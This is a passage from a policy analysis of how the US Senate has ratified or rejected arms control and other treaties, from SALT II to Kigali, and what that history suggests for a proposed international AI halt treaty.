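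START II passed under Bill Clinton, but George H.W. Bush had negotiated and signed it. The outcome was so certain that Majority Leader Bob Dole tried to cancel the roll call, which went ahead only because Sam Nunn objected, according to the Congressional Record (1996). These easy votes show little about how to win over reluctant senators. The Chemical Weapons Convention, New START and the Kigali Amendment are more useful examples because all three passed under Democratic presidents against substantial Republican opposition.

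### How Clinton won half the Republicans in 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons and opens chemical plants to international inspectors. The Bush administration signed it in January 1993, a week before Clinton took office. Clinton first sought a vote in September 1996 but gave up after Dole, by then his Republican opponent for the presidency, objected in a letter to Majority Leader Trent Lott.

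By the next spring Clinton had a deadline, because the convention would take effect on April 29, 1997, whether or not the United States had joined. Countries outside it would have no say in running the inspections, and members would restrict trade in certain chemicals with them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby, warned that American companies could lose $600 million a year in sales, so the companies that would have to admit the inspectors were lobbying for the treaty.

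The convention also took little away from the armed forces, because an earlier law already required the United States to destroy its chemical weapons. One senator pointed out in the Congressional Record that even the convention's critics did not want to keep them.

Clinton's officials spent several months negotiating the resolution of ratification with the Senate. The final text contained 28 agreed conditions, according to the White House's *To the Senate of the United States* (1997). Many of them answered a specific complaint, as the summary in Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* shows:

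- If the owner of a site refused to admit inspectors, American officials would need a search warrant. For a challenge inspection, this had to be a criminal warrant based on probable cause.
- Samples taken in the United States could not go to foreign laboratories.
- If an inspector leaked an American company's secrets and the company lost money, the president had to withhold half of the annual American contribution to the inspecting organization, unless that organization waived the inspector's legal immunity.
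- The president had to submit any amendment to the convention to the Senate.
- The United States would generally pay no more than $25 million a year toward the organization until 2000.

Senators would probably want similar terms in an AI halt treaty, which would also bring foreign inspectors onto private property. The warrant condition could block some of those inspections. Under the MIRI draft, a country can request a challenge inspection on suspicion, but a suspicion that satisfies China might not amount to probable cause in an American court.

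Republican opponents wanted five more conditions, which the administration considered fatal. One would have kept the United States out until Russia ratified the convention, and another would have required new negotiations on two of its articles. Senators struck out all five on the day of the final vote, needing only a simple majority each time.

Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the convention to the end but let it leave his committee. The week before the vote, Clinton agreed to fold two foreign policy agencies into the State Department, as Helms had long wanted. The Senate also passed a separate bill on chemical weapons, which the convention's opponents could point to as their own. The Congressional Record (1997) shows that the Senate took the convention from the committee on April 23 under a prior agreement.

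Dole changed his position that same day, appearing with Clinton at the White House to say that the new conditions had met his concerns. He had led Senate Republicans until the previous June and been the party's presidential nominee in November, so his endorsement made a yes vote much safer. The Joint Chiefs and Colin Powell, their former chairman, had also urged approval, according to a floor speech in the Congressional Record. Lott announced his support on April 24, after Clinton promised in writing to withdraw from the convention if other members used it to spread chemical weapons technology.

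That day 29 of the 55 Republicans voted yes, along with all 45 Democrats, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*. Clinton had needed 22 Republicans, and he got them even though three former Republican defense secretaries, James Schlesinger, Donald Rumsfeld and Caspar Weinberger, had testified against the convention. Schlesinger would do much to defeat the test ban two years later.

### What New START cost

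Barack Obama and Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Few people expected a fight over ratification, according to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, because American military leaders and virtually every former Republican secretary of state and defense supported the treaty. START I had expired the previous December, and American inspectors had not been able to visit Russian nuclear bases since.

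Jon Kyl, who had organized the defeat of the test ban, was now the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. He wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. The administration had already sent Congress a ten-year plan to spend about $80 billion on them, and in November it offered roughly $4 billion more over the first five years. This was a side payment, a promise a president makes outside a treaty to win votes for it.

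Republicans had gained six Senate seats on November 2. On November 16, soon after senior officials flew out to see him, Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty before the new members arrived in January. A Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up."

Obama and Majority Leader Harry Reid brought the treaty to the floor in December, during the "lame-duck" session after the election, rather than wait for the new Senate. John Kerry and Richard Lugar managed the debate. On December 21 the Senate voted 67 to 28 to end it, as Isaacs and Reif reported, and the next day it approved the treaty by 71 to 26. All 58 members of the Democratic caucus and 13 Republicans voted yes, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298*. Three other Republicans were absent, which reduced the Republican votes needed from nine to seven.

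A few weeks' delay might have defeated New START. In January 2011 the Democratic caucus shrank to 53, and three of the treaty's 13 Republican supporters left the Senate. A united Democratic caucus and the ten remaining Republican supporters would have provided 63 votes, four fewer than the treaty needed if every senator voted. Mike Lee, Kelly Ayotte and Rob Portman, who replaced the three departing Republicans, all publicly opposed the Law of the Sea convention in 2012.

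The resolution of ratification, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), committed the United States to spend at least as much as the ten-year plan called for. If Congress provided less, the president had 60 days to explain how to make up the shortfall and whether the United States should stay in the treaty. The president had to certify that he intended to modernize or replace the country's nuclear bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and to speed up the design of two new weapons facilities. He also had to tell Russia that the United States would keep improving its missile defenses.

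Kyl voted against the treaty anyway, as did Republican leader Mitch McConnell. The money may have mattered more to Republicans who were closer to voting yes. One of the two facilities was planned for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and both of the state's senators, Lamar Alexander and Bob Corker, voted for the treaty. Two days before the vote, Obama had repeated his promise in a letter to Alexander and Thad Cochran of Mississippi, who both sat on the committee that controls spending. But Lugar and a few moderates would probably have voted yes without that promise, and Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote* gave the final credit to a classified briefing for senators.

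The administration did not keep every part of the bargain. In early 2012 it postponed the other facility, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, for at least five years. Robinson had complained in 1999 of a similar lapse after the 1963 treaty, when money for test readiness dried up. Senators who remember these cases have some reason to discount promises about future budgets.

The Washington Times (2010) noted that New START received the fewest yes votes of any ratified arms control pact of its kind. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving American and Russian long-range nuclear forces without treaty limits for the first time in decades.

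### Two treaties that matched existing law

US law already included the obligations in both the Disabilities Convention and the Kigali Amendment, but the Senate approved only the Kigali Amendment.

The Disabilities Convention is a United Nations treaty that requires members to protect disabled people from discrimination. American law already provided this protection, as the resolution of ratification stated. Bob Dole, who had lost the use of his right arm in World War II, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair on the day of the vote to show his support. John McCain and former president George H.W. Bush also backed the treaty.

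Home-schooling groups led the opposition. They argued that UN officials might overrule parents on the education of disabled children, although the convention's committee could only make recommendations. In September 2012, 36 Republican senators had also signed a letter opposing action on any treaty during that year's lame-duck session, so the timing that had rescued New START now gave Republicans another reason to vote no. In December, only eight of 46 Republicans voted yes, five fewer than the convention needed.

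The Kigali Amendment extends the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, to hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Congress passed a law in December 2020 to cut these gases by 85 percent by 2036. In the Congressional Record's *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (2022), Shelley Moore Capito, the senior Republican on the environment committee, says she supports ratification because Congress has already enacted that law. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022), some Republicans asked Donald Trump to submit the amendment to the Senate during his first term, but he never did.

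Business wanted the Kigali Amendment too. NRDC's *Senate Ratifies Amendment to Global Treaty Phasing-Down Super-pollutant HFCs* describes a coalition ranging from environmental groups to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Manufacturers had reason to join because, from 2033, parties to the amendment must stop trading in HFCs with countries that have not ratified it. The Chamber had also campaigned for the Law of the Sea convention, but staying out of that treaty did not put American exports at risk.

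Even when the Senate considered a treaty on refrigerants, it held a vote about China. The Montreal Protocol treats China as a developing country, which gives it more time to make cuts. Senators voted 96 to 0 to add a condition declaring that China is not a developing country and requiring the secretary of state to propose reclassifying it. The condition was easy to accept because it required only a proposal, not China's agreement. It won over fewer opponents than the unanimous vote suggests. Dan Sullivan of Alaska, who sponsored the condition, voted against the treaty a few minutes later, as did 26 other Republicans.

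### What separates the successes from the failures

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban make the closest comparison. The Senate voted on the convention in April 1997 and on the test ban in October 1999, with the same president, majority leader and Foreign Relations Committee chairman in office and nearly the same party balance. Yet 29 Republicans voted for the convention and only four for the test ban.

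How senators use their time matters more than how much they have. Republicans had months to bargain over the convention, while Lott's schedule for the test ban allowed 12 days. But the Senate approved the ABM Treaty only ten weeks after Richard Nixon signed it, and the Law of the Sea convention has been waiting since 1994. In 1963, senators held nearly three weeks of hearings and 11 days of debate on the Limited Test Ban, according to Time's *Foreign Relations*, and still voted within two months of the signing.

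The INF Treaty benefited from careful examination. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reports that five months of study revealed flaws that Ronald Reagan's administration had missed, and that Secretary of State George Shultz returned to Geneva to settle them with the Soviets before the final debate. With SALT II, by contrast, extra months mainly gave the Soviet Union more opportunities to alarm the Senate.

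Bad news about the other side does not always defeat a treaty, though. In late 1987, as the INF negotiations neared their end, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *As in '79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings* warned of a growing number of damaging disclosures about Soviet behavior and compared them to the report of a Soviet brigade in Cuba that had hurt SALT II. The new disclosures included missile tests over Hawaii and arrests for trying to sell missile defense software to Moscow. Still, only five senators voted against the INF Treaty. Reagan was harder to portray as soft on Moscow than Jimmy Carter had been, and he had enough votes to begin with.

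Some of the treaties that failed also had conditions attached. The Foreign Relations Committee wrote 24 declarations and understandings for the Law of the Sea convention in 2007, and the test ban resolution contained Clinton's six safeguards. The conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention had more effect because doubtful Republicans helped write them and could then tell voters what they had won. By the time Tom Daschle added the safeguards to the test ban resolution, 44 senators had promised Kyl they would vote no.

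Prestigious endorsements are not enough either. The Joint Chiefs supported New START, but they also supported the test ban and the Law of the Sea convention, which the Senate never approved. Dole's endorsement helped Clinton in 1997, but his appearance on the Senate floor in 2012 changed few votes, if any. By then he had been out of the Senate for 16 years, and Republican voters were listening to other people.

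The Senate Republican leader's position fits the record much better. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs persuaded Everett Dirksen to support the Limited Test Ban, and all but eight Republicans voted for it, according to Fascinating Politics' *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Dole supported the INF Treaty and both START treaties, Lott voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and McConnell voted for Kigali. Among the treaties that were not approved, Howard Baker opposed SALT II, Lott opposed the Comprehensive Test Ban, and McConnell opposed the Law of the Sea and Disabilities conventions. New START is the only treaty in the table that passed over the Republican leader's objection, and it needed relatively few Republican votes.

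This pattern probably makes the leaders look more powerful than they are, because they follow their members as well as lead them. Lott became willing to schedule a vote on the test ban treaty only after hearing that most Republicans facing reelection wanted the Senate to defeat it. A leader's support may therefore be a sign that much of the party already supports a treaty.

Presidents made concessions to win support for treaties that failed as well as for treaties that passed. Carter offered new missiles and higher defense spending for SALT II, and Clinton offered a well-funded program to maintain nuclear weapons without testing. Obama's offer had a better chance because he was only a few votes short. In 1963 John F. Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs an active program of underground tests, which the Limited Test Ban allowed.

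In all these cases, presidents tried to win over hawks by promising more of the military activity that the treaty still allowed, though this did not always work. Supporters of an AI halt treaty would find this harder to do. They could offer money for inspections, intelligence or conventional weapons, but promising more powerful AI models would defeat the purpose of the treaty.

Senators have not applied a consistent standard for verification, so it does not clearly separate the treaties that passed from those that failed, even though it featured heavily in the arguments over SALT II and the test ban. The Moscow Treaty contained no verification measures of its own and passed without a no vote. Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted the president to certify that the United States could reliably catch cheating, and the Senate removed that condition.

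Simple verification seems to help. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Kennedy's negotiators left underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban, which removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil. The INF Treaty's verification was also easy to understand. The treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, so any that inspectors found would be a violation. It allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, the same number as the MIRI draft, and stationed Soviet inspectors at a missile plant in Utah. Neither of Utah's senators, both Republicans, voted against it. So the Senate has accepted a rival's inspectors on American soil, though at a single plant and under a president whom conservatives trusted.

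The consequences of staying out explain the contested votes under recent Democratic presidents better than most of these factors. Without the Chemical Weapons Convention, American companies would have lost sales within a few years. Without New START, the United States would have had no inspectors in Russia, and without Kigali, manufacturers faced a future trade ban. For the failed treaties, senators could believe that voting no would change nothing, because American nuclear testing had stopped in 1992, the Navy already followed the Law of the Sea's rules, and domestic law already protected disabled Americans. Supporters of these treaties did warn of longer-term harm, but it was harder to see. The pattern rests on only a handful of cases.

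An AI halt treaty would require the United States to give up an advantage over China, which is a larger sacrifice than any of these treaties required. The Chemical Weapons Convention covered weapons the country was already destroying, and Kigali followed a law Congress had already passed. The INF Treaty required more, since the United States had to destroy missiles it had only recently placed in Europe, but the Soviet Union had to destroy about twice as many.

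## How much do party and ideology decide treaty votes?

Ideology and party both predict very well how a senator will vote on a contested treaty. Since the 1990s the two have overlapped so closely that statistical analysis can barely separate them. Presidents and Senate leaders also keep most doubtful treaties from reaching a vote.

### Ideology or party?

*Treaty-Making and Partisan Politics* (DeLaet and Scott, 2006) found that conservatives were less likely to support arms control treaties in Senate votes from 1960 to 2001, and that party loyalty became more important over that period. Auerswald and Maltzman (2003) studied the conditions that senators attach to treaties, and a review of this research in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) notes that conservatives were also more likely to add reservations. A conservative Senate can therefore make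 a treaty harder to conclude even when there are enough votes to approve it. According to the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), many studies find that party conflict has spread from domestic issues to foreign policy, but some do not.

Most of this work measures ideology with DW-NOMINATE scores, which place every member of Congress on a scale from liberal to conservative. The scores come from recorded votes on all subjects, so senators who usually vote together get similar scores. The website Voteview publishes the scores, and its page on the test ban vote, *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325*, arranges senators by score and draws a line between predicted yes and no votes.

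*Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification* (Jeong 2020) examines whether senators follow their own ideology or opinion in their states. Jeong combined three national polls with census data to estimate support for New START in each state. Estimated support was above half in every state, ranging from about 57 percent in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80 percent in Hawaii and Connecticut. He used the same method for the test ban, but with a single poll. He then used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor raised or lowered the odds of a yes vote.

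| Effect on the odds of a yes vote (standard error) | New START, 2010 | Test ban, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| More conservative score, all senators | −8.1 (3.1) | −7.3 (2.6) |
| More conservative score, Republicans only | −3.5 (1.4) | −2.9 (1.3) |
| More support in the senator's state, all senators | 0.1 (0.8) | 0.4 (1.4) |

An estimate more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. By that test, ideology mattered in both votes, and state opinion had no significant effect once Jeong accounted for ideology. When he left ideology out, state opinion became a significant predictor, because states less supportive of a treaty tended to elect more conservative senators. Jeong concludes that senators who follow their ideology indirectly represent their voters.

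Twenty-six senators voted against New START even though most people in their states wanted it. In a December 2010 CNN poll, about half of Republicans favored the treaty, but only a third of Republican senators voted for it. Public opinion may influence which senators are most reluctant without stopping them from voting no.

Jeong could not test party in the same way, because no Democrat voted against either treaty. The clearest sign that ideology matters apart from party is his finding that moderate Republicans were more likely to vote yes than conservative ones. But only 13 Republicans voted for New START and four for the test ban, so those estimates depend on very few people. The ideology scores are also imperfect, because a Republican who often votes with party leaders out of loyalty will look more conservative than he or she really is.

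*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), published through the Foreign Policy Research Institute, also uses ideology scores but concludes that ideology does not fully explain the opposition to New START. It puts more weight on polarization and elections, and argues that holding the vote after the midterms gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support the treaty. The two studies can be reconciled, because ideology can explain which Republicans were closest to voting yes, while the election calendar helps explain how many of them did.

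The vote on the Disabilities Convention shows how much the Senate had changed since it passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had very similar aims. LegBranch's *Did Strategic Disagreement Kill the Disability Treaty?* (2012) compares the two votes. The Senate passed the act by 91 to 6 in 1990, but the treaty got only 61 votes in 2012. Senators may have become more ideological, or Republicans may have been less willing to give a Democratic president a success. Unlike the act, the treaty also involved a United Nations committee, so some senators could have supported the act and opposed the treaty on principle.

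### The cost of Senate time

Kelley and Pevehouse were interested in treaties that stall even though enough senators support them. They collected 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that were awaiting action at some point after 1967. Presidents sent 320 of these to the Senate, and the United States eventually ratified about three-quarters of the 352. They measured how long each treaty waited for the president to send it to the Senate and then for the Senate to approve it, and estimated what lengthened each of these delays.

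Kelley and Pevehouse's most surprising result is that presidents with more allies in Congress take longer to send treaties to the Senate. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of seats held by the president's party added about a year, or nearly 25 percent, to the delay. A State Department official told them that "Treaties don't have a constituency," and they argue that a president with a strong majority has a chance to pass important domestic laws and doesn't want to use up Senate time on treaties that few voters care about.

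Several things lengthened the wait in the Senate:

- Approval took about 40 percent longer if the treaty also required Congress to pass a law to carry it out. This effect was larger when the president's party held more seats.
- It took nearly 40 percent longer if the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee was more conservative by one standard deviation.
- Approval was about 40 percent slower outside presidential election years. The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years and 4.2 in years with no federal election. Kelley and Pevehouse think this is because senators pass fewer domestic laws as a presidential election approaches, which leaves more time for treaties.

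Kelley and Pevehouse also express some of these delays in years. They calculate, for example, that a human rights treaty under a Republican president waits about six years longer if it needs a new law. Human rights treaties were by far the slowest kind, so the percentages are a better guide to other treaties. Arms control treaties took no longer than environmental ones.

This research helps explain why a few determined opponents can stop a treaty. Richard Lugar complained in 2009 that Senate leaders of both parties were reluctant to force an end to debate on treaties, because that would take time from matters with more domestic appeal. The Law of the Sea convention fits this account well, at least until 2012. Kelley and Pevehouse cite an estimate that more than two-thirds of the Senate sometimes supported it, yet it never reached the floor.

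The theory is less informative about SALT II or New START because Kelley and Pevehouse left out treaties between two countries, most of which are routine agreements on subjects such as taxes and extradition. An AI halt treaty would need new laws, which by their estimates would slow it down. But it would threaten a large industry, so interest groups would almost certainly care about it, and a president who negotiated one would presumably make it a priority.

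### Finding the 67th senator

Political scientists often analyze a vote by asking what the deciding voter will accept. For a treaty, that voter is the pivotal senator, the 67th most willing of 100. If that senator will accept the text, the 66 more willing senators will too, and the treaty passes. If not, the president has to change the text, offer something else, or give up.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, use a simple formula for what a senator will accept. A country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military, and its rival spends a share *f*. The senator's satisfaction is

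(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

The first part is what the country has left for everything else. The fraction *m* / (*m* + *f*) is the country's share of whatever the two countries are competing over, and *g* is how much the senator cares about that competition, so more hawkish senators have a higher *g*.

Suppose each country spends 10 percent of its resources on its military, and the rival offers to cut its share to 8 percent if the United States also makes cuts. If the rival can be trusted, a senator with a *g* of 1 will accept any treaty that leaves American spending above about 7.1 percent. A more hawkish senator, with a *g* of 2, will insist on at least about 7.6 percent. If the rival demands that the United States cut to 7.5 percent, the first senator will vote yes and the second will vote no. If the second senator is pivotal, no treaty can satisfy both the rival and the Senate.

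Kreps and colleagues then add party. A senator in the opposing party gains something from denying the president a victory, so the treaty has to be good enough to outweigh that gain. In the example, a small gain would make the first senator as demanding as the second. The two would then vote the same way, the second from conviction and the first partly from party interest, so it is hard to tell the two motives apart from voting records. Either way, polarization narrows the range of treaties the pivotal senator will accept.

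Kreps and colleagues find that hawkish presidents have an advantage in getting treaties approved, because senators are less likely to suspect them of wanting to cut arms even when doing so is unsafe. Dovish presidents can still succeed, but they usually have to win the endorsement of a hawkish defense expert in the Senate by promising military spending in areas the treaty does not limit.

Party balances give a rough idea of where the 67th vote for a treaty would have to come from. The table assumes that every member of the Democratic caucus is more willing to approve the treaty than anyone outside it. The figures for December 2026 come from Yeas & Nays' *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026) and include two independents in the Democratic caucus.

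| Senate | Democratic caucus | Other senators | Pivotal senator among the others | Share of the others needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 58 | 42 | 9th most willing | 21% |
| 1999 | 45 | 55 | 22nd | 40% |
| 2010 | 58 | 42 | 9th | 21% |
| December 2026 | 47 | 53 | 20th | 38% |

A new Senate takes office in January 2027. Each seat the Democrats gain from the Republicans reduces the number of Republican votes needed by one, and each seat they lose to the Republicans adds one. If the Senate were evenly split, the pivotal senator would be the 17th most willing of 50 Republicans.

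The assumption behind the table is wrong for 1979, when many Democrats had more doubts about SALT II than some Republicans did. If Carter needed about 12 of the 19 senators who wrote to him that December, as the head counts suggest, the pivotal senator could have come from either party. Carter could try to win that senator over by offering more defense spending, without renegotiating the treaty with Moscow.

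By 1999 the parties had almost no ideological overlap, and the 67th senator needed for ratification was among the 44 who had promised Jon Kyl to vote against the test ban. Many of the 44 objected to making the ban permanent, and other countries had refused to relax that term, so probably no text would have satisfied both the 67th senator and America's negotiating partners.

In 2010 the pivotal senator on New START, the one whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority, was a Republican. Obama won that vote by promising to modernize nuclear weapons, without changing the treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Policy and 2010 Midterms* warned before the vote that Republican gains in the next Senate could put two-thirds out of reach. Under the new party balance, the pivotal senator would have been the 14th most willing of 47 Republicans.

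As moderates disappeared, the pivotal senator moved from a middle group drawn from both parties into the opposing party. This does not always hurt a president. Carter and Obama had the same number of Democratic seats, but Obama could count on all of them, while Carter had to win over another Republican for every Democrat he lost. The change hurts most when the president's party has only about half the seats, because the president then needs at least a third of the opposing party's senators, who rarely vote against their party.

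### Treaties that presidents never send

Senate votes make the Senate look more willing to approve treaties than it is. Jeong points out that presidents are unlikely to submit a treaty without overwhelming support, so most treaties that come to a vote pass easily. In 1995 Jesse Helms and 26 cosponsors introduced a resolution urging Bill Clinton not to send the Senate the Convention on the Rights of the Child. George W. Bush's administration signed a tobacco control convention, and as a senator Barack Obama joined a letter asking Bush to submit it, but six years into his own presidency Obama had not submitted it either.

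The Senate approves many uncontroversial treaties by unanimous consent, without recording individual votes, so roll calls overrepresent disputed treaties. This makes senators look more divided over treaties in general than they are. This bias runs in the opposite direction from the one created when presidents hold back treaties because they expect to lose, but it does not correct for it.

Kelley and Pevehouse tested whether their results on Senate delays were distorted by which treaties presidents chose to send to the Senate, and found no sign that they were. But they could only test treaties that the United States had signed. A president who expects the Senate to reject a treaty may never negotiate it, or may choose a form of agreement that does not need a two-thirds vote.

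That seems to have happened more often since 2009. *The Death of Article II Treaties?* (Hathaway) reports that the Senate approved an average of just over 15 treaties a year between 1930 and 1999. George W. Bush submitted well over 100 in eight years, and the Senate approved most of them. Obama submitted only 38, and the Senate approved 15 during his presidency, about as many as it once averaged in a year. *Senate Approves Two More Treaties, Bringing Obama Administration's Treaty Record to Fifteen* (Bellinger 2016) counts nine in his first term and six in his second. Four of the six were about fisheries and two about extradition.

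Donald Trump submitted one treaty in his first two years. Bromund's *Treaties in the Age of Donald Trump* (2019) notes in Trump's defense that the Senate approved six treaties during that time, but Hathaway's figures indicate that Obama had submitted them. The pace of submissions has not recovered. In August 2026 the newest treaty on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's website was a legal assistance agreement with the United Arab Emirates, dated six days before Trump's second term began. The list seems to have gaps, so it may be missing a more recent treaty.

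Part of the decline may have nothing to do with the Senate. Hathaway suggests that the United States needs fewer tax and extradition treaties because it already has them with most countries. But presidents have not lost interest in international agreements generally. Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012) found in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* that Obama, in his first three years, made executive agreements about as often as earlier presidents but used treaties far less.

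Jeffrey Peake, a political scientist at Clemson University, told the university that since the start of the century presidents have more often abandoned treaties in favor of executive agreements. His book *Dysfunctional Diplomacy* (2023) connects this shift to polarization. Roll Call reported that his earlier paper on the Bush and Obama administrations found that presidents make 95 percent of their international agreements as executive agreements, and that most of the treaties they did submit stalled without a vote. The stalled treaties are better evidence for his argument than the 95 percent figure, because executive agreements have greatly outnumbered treaties for decades.

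Even so, polarization does not explain every stalled treaty. Senate leaders prefer to approve treaties by unanimous consent, so one senator's objection can force them to either spend days on a treaty or drop it. Tax treaties have mostly stalled since 2011, often because one senator or a small group objected on grounds such as privacy (Saito 2026, summarizing new research in *SSRN Review Roundup*). Many of these treaties may have had two-thirds support all along. The Senate approved a tax treaty with Chile by 95 votes to 2 in June 2023, more than ten years after receiving it.

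### Is two-thirds out of reach?

Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (April 2022) argued that the Senate often could not reach a two-thirds majority for major treaties, largely because of polarization. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2020) had made a similar point, citing research by Kenneth Schultz, who coauthored *The Ratification Premium*. Within five months of the Roll Call article, the Senate approved two important treaties. It voted 95 to 1 in August to admit Finland and Sweden to NATO, and it approved the Kigali Amendment in September with 21 Republican votes. In 2017 it had approved Montenegro's NATO membership by 97 to 2.

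The NATO votes show that polarization has not made a two-thirds majority impossible, but they are weak evidence about arms control. Admitting a country to NATO commits the United States to defend it, but it does not require the United States to give up any weapons, and it appeals to senators who want to be tough on Russia. The model would predict easy approval, because the most hawkish senators had little reason to object.

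The Kigali Amendment is a better test, since many Republicans opposed it and the pivotal senator was a Republican. Its approval shows that a Democratic president can still win enough Republican votes. But the amendment passed only narrowly even though it required little beyond existing law, and the Disabilities Convention, which also required little, failed.

The Senate has not voted on a treaty limiting American weapons since New START in 2010. Nobody knows how the current Senate would vote on one, but presidents' reluctance to submit such treaties suggests that they are not optimistic. Other foreign policy votes are not encouraging either. On September 24, 2026, senators rejected a war powers resolution on Iran by 50 votes to 49, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul were among the few Republicans who voted for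 it, and John Fetterman, a Democrat, voted against it. But Republicans had to defy a president of their own party to support that resolution, and they would not have to do so to support a treaty negotiated by Trump or another Republican president.

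## What restraint survived after the treaties failed?

All three agreements affected American conduct even though the Senate approved none of them. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to SALT II's main numerical limits until late 1986. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, and it follows nearly all of the Law of the Sea convention except the rules on seabed mining. Supporters of an AI halt treaty would hope for similar restraint if the Senate did not approve it.

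### What a signature commits a country to

A country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it does not yet have to carry out its terms. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must avoid acts that "would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has not ratified it, but the State Department regards Article 18 as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined the convention.

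The duty under Article 18 is narrow. *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* (Rydberg, 2024) gives the example of a country that promises not to fortify a place on its border and then builds a fort there before ratification. No court or tribunal has found a breach of Article 18.

A broader duty would raise a constitutional problem in the US. Presidents sign treaties without asking the Senate, so if a signature required the country to obey a treaty's main terms, a president could impose them without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Partly for this reason, Bradley (2007) argues in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* that Article 18 rules out only acts that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or benefit from it, once they ratify.

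A country ends the duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. The clearest way is a letter to the treaty's depositary, the official who keeps the signed text. George W. Bush's administration sent one about the International Criminal Court in 2002, and Donald Trump's sent one about the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. But Article 18 does not require a letter, and presidents have often been vaguer. Bush's officials said repeatedly that the United States would stay out of the Kyoto Protocol but never notified the UN.

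### SALT II lasted until the 131st bomber

In 1980 Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would comply with SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did, and Leonid Brezhnev made a similar statement. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" in his campaign, and his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told the Foreign Relations Committee that the administration considered it dead and had informed the Soviets. That ended the legal duty, but in May 1982 Reagan promised not to undercut the SALT agreements if Moscow showed equal restraint, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* (Holmes, 1985), a critical Heritage Foundation paper, said the United States was obeying the treaty "as if it were law."

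The limits that mattered most covered missiles with multiple warheads. Each side could have 820 launchers for these missiles on land and 1,200 on land and submarines combined. A higher limit of 1,320 also counted bombers carrying cruise missiles. In a statement on May 27, 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986), Reagan said that when the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union had about 600 of these missile launchers on land and about 750 on land and submarines combined. By 1986 it was within a few launchers of the 820 and 1,200 limits.

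Reagan cited those figures to show that SALT II permitted a buildup, and he was right. The number of Soviet ballistic missile warheads had risen from about 7,000 to more than 9,000. But judging by the same figures, the launcher limits seem to have worked, because the Soviet Union had built up to them but not past them.

Neither side had inspectors in the other's country. Each relied on its own intelligence and took complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in Geneva. Reagan also reported to Congress on Soviet compliance. His first report, published by the Reagan Library (1984), made three charges about SALT II:

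- The Soviets were encrypting missile test data, which made it harder to verify compliance. The report called this a violation.
- They had tested a second new type of ICBM, the SS-25, although the treaty allowed only one. A missile counted as new if, for example, its length or launch weight differed from an existing type's by more than 5 percent. The Soviets denied that the SS-25 was a prohibited new type. The report called it a "probable" violation and the evidence "somewhat ambiguous."
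- They had probably deployed an older banned missile, the SS-16, but again the evidence was ambiguous.

Pike and Rich (1984) analyzed the charges for the Federation of American Scientists. They noted that Senate conservatives had demanded the report as further proof of Soviet deception, and that Moscow had offered to resolve the encryption dispute. By June 1985, however, Reagan was calling the SS-25 a "clear and irreversible violation." The two governments could agree more easily on how many launchers existed than on whether a missile was new.

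To stay within the limits, the United States had to retire old launchers as new ones entered service. Reagan dismantled a missile submarine for this purpose in 1985, which he called going "the extra mile." Moscow still accused the United States of gradually "crawling" out of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. In May 1986, Reagan announced that SALT would no longer determine the size of American forces. He retired two more old submarines that summer because he did not think they were worth overhauling. On November 28, the United States exceeded the limit of 1,320 when it deployed its 131st bomber equipped with cruise missiles.

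In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan gave Soviet violations as his primary reason for abandoning the SALT II limit. He also noted that the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. The timing suggests another reason, since staying within the limit would now have meant scrapping weapons the United States wanted to keep. Reagan had been willing to give up a submarine in 1985, while he still hoped for a Soviet response, so both explanations are probably partly right.

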